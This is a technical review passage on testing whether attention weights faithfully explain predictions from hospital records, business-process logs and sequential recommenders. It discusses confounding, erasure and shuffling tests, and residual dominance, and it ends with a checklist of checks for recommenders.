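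Because longer histories spread attention over more events, analysts should also multiply each weight by the number of visible events before comparing groups of patients. A weight of 0.02 equals the uniform share in a history of 50 events but is 20 times the uniform share in a history of 1,000.

An early position also means different things: a more active gene in models that sort genes by activity, but an older event in an event history. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the earliest positions contributed most to predictions of cell type, but could not tell from this whether the model used position as a shortcut or active genes were more informative. The trigger-and-copy task is closer to an event history because its order matters, but its distances are counted in tokens, with no equivalent of elapsed time. A model could learn the right rule for varied numbers of events and still fail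 when the same events are further apart in time.

CSSI groups cells by their state when they are measured. Grouping patients by events that happen after those under study can create associations that do not exist in the population. For example, suppose heart attacks and broken hips are unrelated, and a hospital admits people with either. Among admitted patients, those without a heart attack are more likely to have a broken hip. Analysts should therefore group patients using only information from before the events under study.

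The most important difference is in the evidence about causes. Biologists can silence a gene in thousands of cells and compare them with untreated cells. Deleting a diagnosis from a patient's record shows how the model responds, but not what would have happened to the patient without the disease.

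## Judging attention in medical records and other irregular data

Hospital staff decide which tests to run and when, and they test more often when a patient worries them. An entry in a medical record therefore reflects the staff's decisions as well as the patient's condition, and a large attention weight on it may be due to either.

### What makes the records irregular

Monitors record heart rate every few minutes, while doctors usually order a liver test only once or twice a day. The interval also depends on the patient. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) point out in *CVTA* that hospitals measure lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, every two to four hours in unstable patients and every six to twelve hours in more stable ones. In their data from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, 97.8% of the possible values on a shared timeline are missing.

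Event histories vary widely in length. *X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) left out the longest records in its dataset, one of which had 199,913 events, and the remaining histories still ranged from 6 to 7,888 events.

Medical records also contain many kinds of events. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) trained a model called BERT-LER, whose vocabulary has about 79,000 diagnosis codes, 66,000 drug codes and 4,680 laboratory tests. Some codes mean the same thing. For example, albuterol inhalers, which relieve asthma symptoms, appear under several codes because prescribers and pharmacies use different systems. Duplicate codes split attention between them, as do repeated entries of the same diagnosis across visits, so analysts should add up the duplicates' attention scores and erase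 them together.

### How models represent time gaps

The simplest approach is to give the model each event's age as a number. Huang and colleagues take the logarithm of the number of hours between the event and the prediction, rescale it, multiply it by a learned vector, and add the result to the event's own vector. Before rescaling, the logarithm is 0 for an event from an hour ago, 3.2 for one from a day ago, and 9.1 for one from a year ago. A difference of a few hours therefore changes the logarithm noticeably for recent events but hardly at all for old ones. When Huang and colleagues scored how much each component of an event contributed to the predictions, its age and numerical value scored higher than the code that identifies it.

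CVTA, the model by Joshi and Hauskrecht, uses time in the attention calculation itself. For each variable, such as potassium, it stores the latest value, the time since that measurement, and the slope between the last two values. One attention calculation uses the latest values and another uses the slopes. In the first, the key for variable $f$ is

$$k_f = \sin\big(w_f(\delta_f + \Delta T) + b_f\big) + m_f$$

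where $\delta_f$ is the time since the last measurement, $\Delta T$ is how far ahead the model is predicting, and $w_f$ and $b_f$ are learned vectors. The vector $m_f$ indicates whether the record contains any measurement of the variable. The query depends only on which variable the model is predicting, and the measured result enters only through the value vector.

The weights in the heat map depend on which variables staff have measured and how long ago, but not on the results. A normal potassium result and a dangerously high one, taken at the same time, receive the same weight, so an abnormal result cannot be the reason for a large weight.

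To measure how much timing matters, Joshi and Hauskrecht set every elapsed time to zero. The squared error of the forecasts rose by 4% to 7% on three hospital datasets, where the next measurement was typically one to six hours away. It rose by 69% on a fourth, which has timestamps to the second and a typical wait of under two minutes. These figures probably understate the importance of timing, because the model still had the slopes, which include the time between measurements. Their reported average increase of 24% also includes a 33% rise on weather data, where the errors were so small that the rise is within the variation between training runs.

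### Tests that reflect a doctor's concern

As the Boston data showed, a test can predict an outcome without affecting it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate. Doctors order a lactate test for 30 of these 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Of the 125 tested patients, 24% deteriorate, compared with 2.3% of the untested patients. A model that predicts deterioration from whether a test was ordered is relying on the doctors' judgement.

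Du and colleagues examined how much test results add beyond the fact that a test was done. BERT-LER normally represents each result by its decile among all patients. In a second version, they kept the test codes but removed the deciles, so its input showed that a patient had a sodium test but not whether sodium was low. The table gives AUROC for both versions and for a model given only diagnoses and basic demographics.

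| Prediction | Full model | Tests without results | Diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.622 |
| Asthma exacerbation | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.665 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Low sodium in the next test | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.63 |
| Low blood sugar in the next test | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The test results hardly mattered for predicting loss of asthma control but mattered a great deal for predicting the next sodium level. The model in the middle column had drugs and procedures as well as test orders, and the diagnosis-only model had none of these, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of the orders. A version with drugs and procedures but no test codes would show how much the orders contribute.

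An analyst can similarly separate the effect of a test's result from the effect of its presence in the record for a single prediction, by changing the result and then removing the test. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for a patient with a high lactate result. The predicted risk falls to 28% if the result is changed to normal, and to 12% if the test is removed. Most of the effect comes from the presence of the test. An attention heat map might show the same weight on the test whether the model was using its presence or its result.

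### RETAIN and two sets of weights

Many clinical claims for attention go back to a model for predicting heart failure. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, wanted the accuracy of a recurrent network along with an exact account of how much each diagnosis, drug and procedure added to the prediction. Ordinary attention models of the time first ran the inputs through a recurrent network, so each weight applied to a mixture. RETAIN keeps the inputs separate and uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights. It works in five steps:

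1. Each medical code has a learned vector. The vector $v_j$ for visit $j$ is the sum of the vectors for the codes recorded at that visit.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from newest to oldest and gives each one a score. A softmax turns the scores into visit weights $\alpha_j$, which add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network, also reading backwards, produces a vector $\beta_j$ for each visit. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, and each one scales or reverses the matching entry of the visit vector.
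4. The model multiplies the visit vectors by both sets of weights and adds them up: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j)$.
5. A final layer with weights $W$ turns $c$ into a predicted risk.

Because a visit vector is a plain sum of code vectors, the final score splits exactly into one part for each code. The contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$, with code vector $u_k$, is

$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot u_k)\,x_{jk}$$

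where $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the code is present and 0 if not. In a small example with two-entry vectors, suppose a visit has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = (0.8, -0.4)$, and the final layer has $W = (2, 1)$.

| Code at the visit | Code vector | After multiplying by $\beta$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart valve disease | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.70 |
| Skin disorder | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.08, −0.16) | 0 |
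| Anticoagulant | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.4, −0.2) | −0.50 |

All three codes have the same visit weight, 0.5, but one doubles the predicted odds of heart failure, one leaves them unchanged, and one lowers them. Choi and colleagues state that $\alpha$ shows which visit influenced the prediction but not why. A heat map of visit weights alone would omit most of the explanation RETAIN provides.

The contributions divide up the existing score exactly, but they do not predict the result of an erasure test. They are calculated with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, although the model computes both from the same codes. Deleting the anticoagulant would change the weights on its own visit and on every other visit, so the prediction would not simply rise by 0.50.

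Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN on records from a Californian health system, with 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of each code. The main version of RETAIN used the order of visits but not their dates. Adding the logarithm of the days since the first visit raised AUROC by 0.003, which is less than the standard deviation of the estimates (about 0.008). In this task, unlike in second-by-second monitoring, the exact gaps between visits seem to have added little information beyond their order.

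The evidence for the explanations came from a single patient, who had skin problems first and heart problems later. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, which is plausible. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%, which is evidence that the model used the order. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the original record, the predicted risk fell to 21.6%. This cannot support their suggestion that proper medication can help the patient, because they changed only the record, and the model had learned from patients whose doctors chose their treatment. Patients who receive these drugs may have better follow-up, for example, and the model would then predict a lower risk for them even if the drugs did nothing.

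In a later comparison by Du and colleagues, none of RETAIN's top features for predicting anaemia had a clear link to the condition, although RETAIN's AUROC of 0.80 was well above the diagnosis-only model's 0.69. Either the contribution scores are misleading, or the model relies on real patterns that doctors would not think of, such as which tests tend to come together. Removing the top features and measuring the change would help decide between these explanations.

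Later models kept RETAIN's two levels of attention, but some dropped the design that made its contributions exact. *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* (Trottet, Allam and colleagues, 2024) uses separate networks for clinical measurements, drugs and patients' own reports, which suits data of different types recorded at different times. The model assigns one set of attention weights to events of the same type and another to the types themselves. But a recurrent network processes each sequence before the attention layer, so each weight again applies to a mixture of events.

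### Gradient-weighted attention on hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared explanation methods by how much they reveal about what a model uses. They used MIMIC-IV records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a transformer, a recurrent model called StageNet, and StageNet with an added attention layer.

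They tested six methods on about 1,000 patients per task. Three of them, gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients and LIME, were covered in earlier sections. The other three were SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs; DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input; and GIM, which adjusts the gradients to allow for self-repair. The baseline was random highlighting. Each explanation's score was its comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus its sufficiency, so an explanation had to do well on both to score highly.

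| Method | Wins against random highlighting | Losses to gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Gradient-weighted attention has only six comparisons because StageNet has no attention weights without the added layer. Its lead over integrated gradients is small. If each comparison were a coin toss, a method chosen in advance would win at least four of six about a third of the time. Its advantage in speed is much clearer, as it ran about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. The methods' relative speeds imply about 41 hours for integrated gradients and under three for gradient-weighted attention.

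They conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful guide "when leveraged properly". The qualification matters because they did not test raw attention weights. The benchmark supports the product of weights and gradients, but it cannot show how much of the success comes from the weights. Testing raw weights and gradients separately would answer that.

Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret. They report no loss of accuracy, which slightly overstates the results. With the added layer, StageNet's AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis, and its F1 score for ketoacidosis fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Other measures barely changed or improved a little.

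Like any test of faithfulness, the benchmark doesn't identify what causes death or ketoacidosis. If a model relied on the fact that a lactate test was done, an explanation that highlighted the test would score well.

### Masking the most attended variables

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested raw attention weights directly on PhysioNet, a dataset with 37 variables. They used Serrano and Smith's method to erase the weights of the three most attended variables and rescale the rest, then measured the forecast error. They repeated this with the three least attended variables.

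Masking the top three raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 from a usual level of about 0.0023, making it nearly 20 times as large. Masking the bottom three barely changed the error (by about −0.00001). The effect of masking the top three varied widely between targets. The error became 47 times as large for sodium but rose by only 43% for ALT, a liver enzyme.

The result shows that CVTA's forecasts depend on the heavily weighted variables, which a heat map alone could not establish. It is weaker evidence that the weights rank the variables correctly, because a variable with almost no weight adds almost nothing to the output, so masking it can hardly matter. Masking three random variables, or the fourth to sixth most attended, would have been a more demanding comparison.

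The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. In one example, the model predicts creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and the top three variables have 91% of the attention. Without them, the remaining weights grow elevenfold, giving a mixture unlike anything in training. Some of the error may come from this disruption rather than from the loss of relevant information. A forecast that repeats the last value would be a useful reference, since if the masked model does worse than that, lost information can't be the only cause.

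The last value also reaches the forecast without passing through attention, because CVTA adds its two attention outputs to the latest measurement. The attention weights can therefore explain at most the predicted change from that measurement. For a patient whose last lactate measurement was 16.96, the model predicted 21.33, of which attention supplied 4.37. Lactate received 17% of the attention in this example, less than bicarbonate with 22%, yet 80% of the predicted level came directly from the last lactate measurement.

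Joshi and Hauskrecht give a physiological reason for each heavily weighted variable in this example, such as that bicarbonate falls as lactate builds up. These reasons are medically sound, but they cannot explain how the model responded to this patient's dangerous lactate level, because the model would have given the same weights to a healthy patient measured at the same times.

### Attention in business-process logs

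Companies keep similar event histories of loan applications, building permits and repair requests. *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (Spaeh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the next step in such a process and when it will happen. The model uses one kind of attention to weigh the fields attached to a single event, such as the employee, the loan amount or the applicant's credit score, and another to weigh the past events.

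In one loan application, the first kind gave 95% of its weight to the credit score, and the model predicted with near certainty that the customer would accept the offer. The high weight alone would not show that the prediction depended on the score, but when Spaeh and colleagues replaced the score with one from another case, the prediction changed from "accepted" to "refused".

They repeated the experiment at 48 confident predictions in each of four logs, replacing one field at a time. In a log with five fields, replacing the most attended field did the most damage in 94% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. In the credit-score log, which has twelve fields, the figure was 83%, compared with about 8% by chance. Replacing a field that had a middling attention weight had no measurable effect. In two logs of building permits, where the fields hardly help prediction, the match between attention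 and damage was weaker but still better than chance.

This is among the best evidence for raw attention weights in any event model, although it covers only predictions the model was sure of. The design probably helps because the model encodes each field separately and applies attention directly to the fields, so a weight on the credit score refers only to the credit score. Serrano and Smith found the same advantage in text classifiers that did not mix words before the attention layer. Using values from real cases also avoids some of the unnatural inputs that deletion creates.

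Low weights are less informative than high ones here. The name of the current step predicted the next step better than any other field, but it received less than an equal share of the attention. The model already gets the name by another route, as happens with the last measurement in CVTA, so a small weight on a field does not mean the model ignores it.

Attention also reduced the harm from irrelevant fields. Spaeh and colleagues added fields of random categories to a building-permit log, raising the number of fields from 24 to 100. Accuracy fell from 51.7% to 49.2% with attention, but from 50.1% to 36.6% in a version that summed all the fields. Neither version learned to ignore the fields completely, since a model with no fields reached 53.6%.

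The evidence for the second kind of attention is much weaker. Spaeh and colleagues show one heat map over 15 past events and note that the model attends to relevant earlier steps, such as the completion of the application. They also report that 47% to 59% of the attention in three logs goes to events at least four steps back, and conclude that the model uses more than the most recent events. Equal attention over 15 events would put 73% of the weight that far back, so the figures show no preference for distant events. Replacing old events and measuring how the predictions change would test whether the model uses them.

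The replacement test shows what the model uses, but not whether the credit score causes the customer's response. If the bank enters or updates the score only after the customer responds, the score reflects the outcome. The test would still show the model depending on it just as strongly, but the forecast would be useless when the bank needs it, before the customer responds.

### What agreement with clinical knowledge can show

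Many medical studies judge explanations by whether they match what doctors already know. In their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn that clinical papers often mistake attention weights for measures of importance. They nevertheless credit attention with "genuine interpretability" in a model of anaesthetic depth, because the weights on slow brain waves grew as anaesthesia deepened, as physiology would suggest. This agreement with physiology is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026) also acknowledge the problem in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*. They propose having clinical experts review the attention patterns to separate informative ones from those that only look plausible, but expert review also tests only plausibility.

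Explanations that do not rely on attention have the same problem. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller transformer to imitate the predictions of a large pretrained model of health records, then applied SHAP to this surrogate to explain the large model. Of the events that SHAP marked as important for long hospital stays, 31% were on a list of clinically established predictors, compared with 27% for transfers to intensive care. Heart rate, blood pressure and temperature were the most common.

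These percentages mean little without a baseline, because hospitals record vital signs constantly. If vital signs made up 30% of all events, a method that picked events at random would score about as well. The measure also counts every occurrence of a code, so repetition inflates it. Comparing vital signs' share of the important events with their share of all events would correct for both problems.

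The surrogate also differs from the model it is supposed to explain. For transfers to intensive care, it identified only a quarter of the patients whom the original model flagged. The reported accuracy of 99.4% is consistent with a test set containing just four such patients, of whom the surrogate identified one. The surrogate also took at most 2,048 events as input, while the average history had about 2,400. Even if SHAP describes the surrogate well, it provides only weak evidence about the original model.

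Du and colleagues avoid this problem with BERT-LER by applying integrated gradients to the model itself. In the asthma tasks, the highest-scoring inputs included codes for persistent asthma, frequent albuterol use and obesity, all known risk factors. Du and colleagues describe this check as qualitative and leave formal tests of faithfulness to future work. They also warn against interpreting the scores as causal effects. For example, patients use albuterol more when their asthma is poorly controlled, so its use predicts worsening, but taking their inhalers away would be dangerous.

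An explanation that conflicts with clinical knowledge is often more useful than one that agrees with it, because it gives analysts something to investigate. In BERT-LER, an unknown ethnicity slightly lowered the predicted risk of losing asthma control, which Du and colleagues suspect reflects how hospitals collect the data. Agreement can let a problem pass unnoticed, because a finding that makes medical sense gives analysts little reason to check it. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), another lung disease, also ranked high among the predictors, which Du and colleagues considered consistent with the medical literature. But their own rules excluded patients with evidence of COPD before the prediction date, so COPD codes should have been rare or absent in these histories. The rules may have required more than a single code, or the exclusion may have failed for some patients.

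## Judging attention in purchase and browsing histories

Doctors decide which tests enter a medical record. Online shops similarly influence purchase histories, because people mostly choose among the items a site shows them. A large attention weight on a past purchase may therefore reflect the customer's taste or what the site chose to show.

Recommenders usually learn by next-item prediction. The model receives a person's past items in order, such as purchases, film ratings or videos watched. It then scores every item in the catalogue and recommends the highest-scoring ones. Researchers test it by hiding the last item of each history. Recall@20 is the share of histories in which the hidden item appears among the top 20 recommendations. This share is usually low because catalogues are large. For example, SASRec reaches 0.11 on a dataset of Amazon toy purchases with about 12,000 products.

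Many items in a person's history are of little help in predicting the next one. People buy gifts, click by accident, play whatever is popular that day and lose interest in old hobbies. Gifts aren't labeled in the record, so the model has to treat them like any other purchase.

### Feedback from earlier recommenders

Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm*, points out that the next item in a person's history was usually one that an earlier recommender had shown them. A model trained on that history then influences the clicks its successor learns from.

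Suppose a site shows two board games together to 10% of its visitors, and 20% of these visitors click on each game, independently of whether they click on the other. Everyone else has to search for the games, and 1% click on each. Among people who clicked on the first game, 14% also click on the second, compared with 2.6% of people who didn't click on the first, although neither click affects the other. Attending to the first game can therefore help a model trained on these data predict clicks on the second. If the site stops showing the games together, the pattern disappears.

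MovieLens is one of the most widely used datasets for testing recommenders. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains that new users of the MovieLens site rate films from a short list of mostly well-known titles, and the site uses their answers to choose each new list. About half of the users enter all their ratings within a single day. Neighbouring ratings may therefore be similar because the site listed the films together, and the order of the ratings may have little to do with when the user watched the films.

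### Erasing the most attended purchase

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer-based Sequential Recommendation*, removed the highest attention weight in several transformer recommenders. Recall@20 fell only slightly, and in some cases it rose. They concluded that the most attended item often has very little influence on the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer who bought Jenga, a book, an aquarium, a drum, a cell phone, a tea set and a laser screwdriver, in that order, and then bought a sonic screwdriver. SASRec gave a large weight to the drum, which they call totally irrelevant.

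They suggest two causes, position encoding and noisy input. SASRec adds a learned position vector to each item's vector, and this mixture can create meaningless correlations between items and positions. Attention can also easily overfit noisy input, such as gifts and random plays.

Both causes are plausible, but the erasing experiment does not prove that attention chose the wrong items. Other items may make up for the erased one, as in repetitive texts. Average accuracy can also stay the same if erasing an item makes the recommendations correct for some histories and wrong for others. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with erasing a random item, the baseline Serrano and Smith used for text.

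The cases where accuracy rose even support treating the attention weights as explanations. If erasing a highly weighted item improves the recommendations, the model was using that item, as its weight indicated, and the fault is in what the model learned.

Another problem with the drum example is that Zhou and colleagues judged the drum against the sonic screwdriver, which was not in the model's input. The laser screwdriver was also the last item in the history, so the residual connection passed it on in full regardless of its attention weight. Replacing the drum and the laser screwdriver in turn would show which one the recommendation depended on.

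### Recalibrating the weights

Zhou and colleagues built two corrections into a framework called AC-TSR. The spatial calibrator replaces the position vectors. It asks how far apart two items should be if one matters to the other, and compares the answer with the actual distance $d_{ij} = \ln(1+|i-j|)$. The attention score then falls by

$$\frac{\theta^2}{2}\left(d_{ij}-\hat{d}_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{d}_{ij}$ is the distance predicted from the query and key, and $\theta$ is a learned number. If the prediction is one step, the actual distance is three steps and $\theta = 1$, the score falls by 0.24, which reduces the item's attention by about a fifth relative to an item with no penalty. The calibrator makes a similar adjustment for order. In SASRec this can add little, because every item that a position can attend to comes before it.

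The adversarial calibrator is designed to find attention weights that matter to the prediction. During training, one part of the model pushes the weights towards uniform values, using small changes chosen to damage the prediction as much as possible. Another part increases the weights that these changes single out.

The two calibrators together raised SASRec's Recall@10 by an average of 6% across four datasets. The gain was 17% for BERT4Rec, a transformer that reads the history in both directions and learns by filling in hidden items. The calibrators also cut SASRec's speed from 2,482 to 918 predictions per second. A lighter version uses them only during training. The table gives Recall@20 on two of the datasets.

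| Version of SASRec | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0760 | 0.1100 |
| No position vectors | 0.0775 | 0.1170 |
| Spatial calibrator only | 0.0785 | 0.1193 |
| Both calibrators | 0.0817 | 0.1166 |
| Both calibrators, in training only | 0.0768 | 0.1150 |

On Toys, deleting the position vectors worked as well as adding both calibrators. This supports the explanation based on position encoding, but not the one based on noise. On Sports, the adversarial calibrator did add some benefit.

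After calibration, erasing the highest weight clearly lowered accuracy, and the attention weights agreed better with gradients. This improvement in faithfulness is unsurprising, since the training increases whichever weights do the most damage when changed. The new heat maps describe the calibrated model, so they cannot explain the original model's recommendations.

### Masking many items

A more careful test compares items with high and low scores. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation Systems*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) sorted each history by importance score, divided it into about 20 groups, and masked one group at a time. To avoid unnatural inputs, they measured the effect of masking in a second model with the same design, trained on histories with 5% of the items masked at random. They correlated each group's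 average score with the average predicted probability after masking. A faithful method has a correlation near −1, because masking high-scoring items should lower the probability most.

| Model | Attention rollout, short videos | Gradient-weighted attention, short videos | Attention rollout, films | Gradient-weighted attention, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | +0.93 | −0.83 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
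| SASRec | +0.38 | −0.95 | −0.03 | −0.90 |
| BERT4Rec | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

Attention without gradients was unreliable. In the plain transformer, its correlation was almost perfect for both short videos and films, but in the wrong direction for short videos. Some of SASRec's poor results may come from the rollout procedure, which favours early items in models with a causal mask. Multiplying the attention weights by gradients helped in every case, although in the plain transformer the correlation weakened to −0.31 for histories of 1,000 videos.

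These correlations are based on averages over many people, so a method that gave everyone's recent items high scores could do well on films without identifying what mattered to each person. In a second study, *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation*, the same group (Pandey, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shortened each history to its highest-scoring items and measured how well the model still predicted. Choosing items by attention rollout did 11.8% worse on average than keeping the most recent ones, while integrated gradients did 11.2% better.

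The results behind this average differ greatly between datasets. On MovieLens-1M, keeping the most recent items beat every explanation method. On KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos, integrated gradients beat recency by 27.6%, though accuracy there was so low that even small differences are large in percentage terms.

### Reliance on the last item

Recency can be a strong rule because many recommenders depend heavily on the last item. Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, studied this on nine datasets of purchases, reviews, games, films and music. They compared SASRec and two of its variants, DuoRec and BSARec, with BERT4Rec and the recurrent model GRU4Rec.

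They first shuffled the histories given to trained models, either keeping the last item in place or shuffling everything. On sparse datasets such as Toys, where histories are short, SASRec's performance hardly changed when the last item stayed in place but got much worse when everything was shuffled. On MovieLens-1M, shuffling the earlier items hurt performance moderately, and shuffling everything hurt it much more. On Steam (games) and Diginetica (shopping sessions), neither shuffle made much difference.

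The next test used the last-item hit rate from *Measuring Recency Bias In Sequential Recommendation Systems* (Oh and Cho, 2024), which is the share of histories in which the last item the person chose appears among the model's top recommendations. In Oh and Cho's experiments with Amazon beauty products, SASRec put the last item in its top ten 99% of the time, compared with 22% for GRU4Rec. Kozaki and colleagues counted only the model's first recommendation and added the same measure for the second-to-last item. In SASRec and its variants, the last item came first far more often than the one before it, while the gap was much smaller in BERT4Rec and GRU4Rec.

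Attention weights usually change gradually from one position to the next, so they cannot easily explain such a sudden drop. Kozaki and colleagues therefore calculated the mixing ratio before and after adding the residual connection. This ratio is the share of a position's new vector that comes from other positions.

| Dataset | Average history length | Attention alone | With residual | With residual and normalisation |
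|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 8.9 | 0.776 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Sports | 8.3 | 0.775 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| Toys | 8.6 | 0.772 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Video games | 9.5 | 0.798 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Diginetica | 7.9 | 0.721 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Steam | 12.6 | 0.794 | 0.317 | 0.276 |
| BeerAdvocate | 100.8 | 0.959 | 0.301 | 0.287 |
| MovieLens-1M | 165.5 | 0.856 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Zvuk (music) | 419.8 | 0.941 | 0.267 | 0.265 |

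On Toys, other items supply 77% of the attention output but only 12% of the vector after the residual is added. Kozaki and colleagues call this residual dominance. It is about equally strong at the last three positions and in both layers, so it is not specific to the last item. The last item has extra influence because SASRec predicts only from the final position, where the residual connection preserves that item's vector. SASRec also scores candidates by comparing them with this final vector, which explains why it so often recommends the last item again.

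The effect is weaker in longer histories. If the shares from two layers multiplied, the final position would keep 77% of its own content on Toys but only 38% on MovieLens-1M. This fits the finding that shuffling the earlier items did more harm on MovieLens-1M.

The mixing ratio describes how the model combines its inputs, but it cannot show whether a particular input is hard to replace. On Diginetica, the last item also dominates the final vector, yet moving a different item into last place hardly affects accuracy, perhaps because the items in a shopping session are so alike that one can replace another.

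### Weakening the residual connection

To test whether residual dominance is linked to last-item reliance, Kozaki and colleagues reduced the strength of the residual connection in trained models:

$$h_i = \alpha x_i + \text{Attention}(x)_i$$

An ordinary model has $\alpha = 1$. Lowering $\alpha$ at every position and in every layer raised the mixing ratio, made the last item rank first less often, and steadily reduced accuracy.

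The earlier positions still held some useful information. On Toys, the vector at the final position ranked the right item in the top ten for 5.7% of histories. For another 1.9%, it did not, but the vector one position earlier would have. Across the nine datasets, the best single earlier position could have raised the number of correct answers by 24% to 46%, if one knew when to use it. Kozaki and colleagues tested whether weakening the residual corrected the misses for which one of the three previous positions had the right answer. It did in some cases, most often with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

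This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test includes only predictions that were wrong at $\alpha = 1$, so any change to the model can only improve the result. A fair control would measure recovery among misses for which no earlier position had the right answer, or after random changes of the same size. The fall in overall accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the later parts of the network were not trained on such vectors.

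Kozaki and colleagues describe the intervention as a sensitivity test and do not claim that the residual connection alone makes the model rely on the last item. The model could have learned larger attention outputs during training if the earlier items had been more useful. The last item comes to dominate through the residual connection, but this may happen because of the data.

### Whether the last item is the best guide

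Relying on the last item may be a good strategy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Pre-Trained Transformer for Next-Item Recommendation*, ran the same kind of shuffling test on seven datasets and found no significant loss as long as the last item stayed in place. They then trained a transformer on artificial Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. After they fitted a small adaptor to real products, the model beat the best recommenders trained from scratch by 3% to 14% on NDCG@10, a score that rises as the right item ranks higher. The model also used product descriptions, which those recommenders did not, so the Markov training may not explain the whole gain. But a much larger language model with the same descriptions and the same kind of adaptor did worse on all five datasets tested, though by only about 1% on one of them.

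In *Your Causal Self-Attentive Recommender Hosts a Lonely Neighborhood*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) also found that the models whose attention focused most on recent items predicted best overall.

Oh and Cho argue the opposite, that too much emphasis on recent items harms recommendations. When they barred the last item from the recommendation list, NDCG@5 rose by up to 43%. However, this only freed a place on the list that a repeat of the last item had wasted, without reducing the model's reliance on that item. They also object that people get bored with suggestions resembling what they just looked at. This is reasonable, but accuracy on past data cannot show whether it is true.

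The shuffling tests also don't establish that only the last item matters, because a model can still use the shuffled items as an unordered summary of someone's taste. Xu and colleagues interpret their own results this way.

On the standard datasets, then, the last item predicts well enough to justify much of its influence. That influence becomes a weakness when the last item is there by accident. In the second study, Pandey and colleagues imitated accidental clicks by replacing recent items in test histories with random ones. On KuaiRand, keeping the most recent items then did worse than keeping random ones. The last item can also predict the next one well without causing it. Fan and colleagues found that hiding the ratings just before the target harmed predictions on MovieLens the most, and they attribute much of the success of sequential models there to how the site chooses its lists.

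### Checks to run on a recommender

The order of these checks matters, because a result from one can make a later one uninformative.

1. Shuffle whole test histories. Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, did this on 15 datasets, and SASRec's hit rate fell by anything from 2% on Yelp to 90% on the music dataset 30Music. If accuracy hardly falls for two different kinds of model, order matters little in the data, and the next shuffle cannot reveal much about the last item.
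2. Keep the last item in place and shuffle the others, then delete the others. If only deletion does harm, the model uses the earlier items as an unordered summary. If neither does, a heat map of the earlier items explains almost nothing about the model's accuracy.
3. Measure how often the last and second-to-last items come first, before filtering out past purchases. A large gap suggests that the final vector stays close to the last item. A low rate does not rule out reliance, because a model can use a phone purchase to recommend a case. Where people often buy the same thing again, a high rate may be correct.
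4. Calculate the mixing ratio at the final position with and without the residual connection. If it drops sharply, the attention map describes only a small part of the final vector, and anyone who publishes the map should show the residual share beside it.
5. Replace the most attended item with a random product, and compare the effect with replacing a randomly chosen item and the last item. Record how much each person's recommendations change as well as the average accuracy. If they change more than they do for a randomly chosen item, the weight is informative. If accuracy also improves, the item was misleading the model. Repeat the test with gradient-weighted attention.
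6. Add an unrelated click to the end of each test history. If most of the recommendations switch to the new topic, the model is too easily misled by accidents and gifts, however accurate it is on clean histories.
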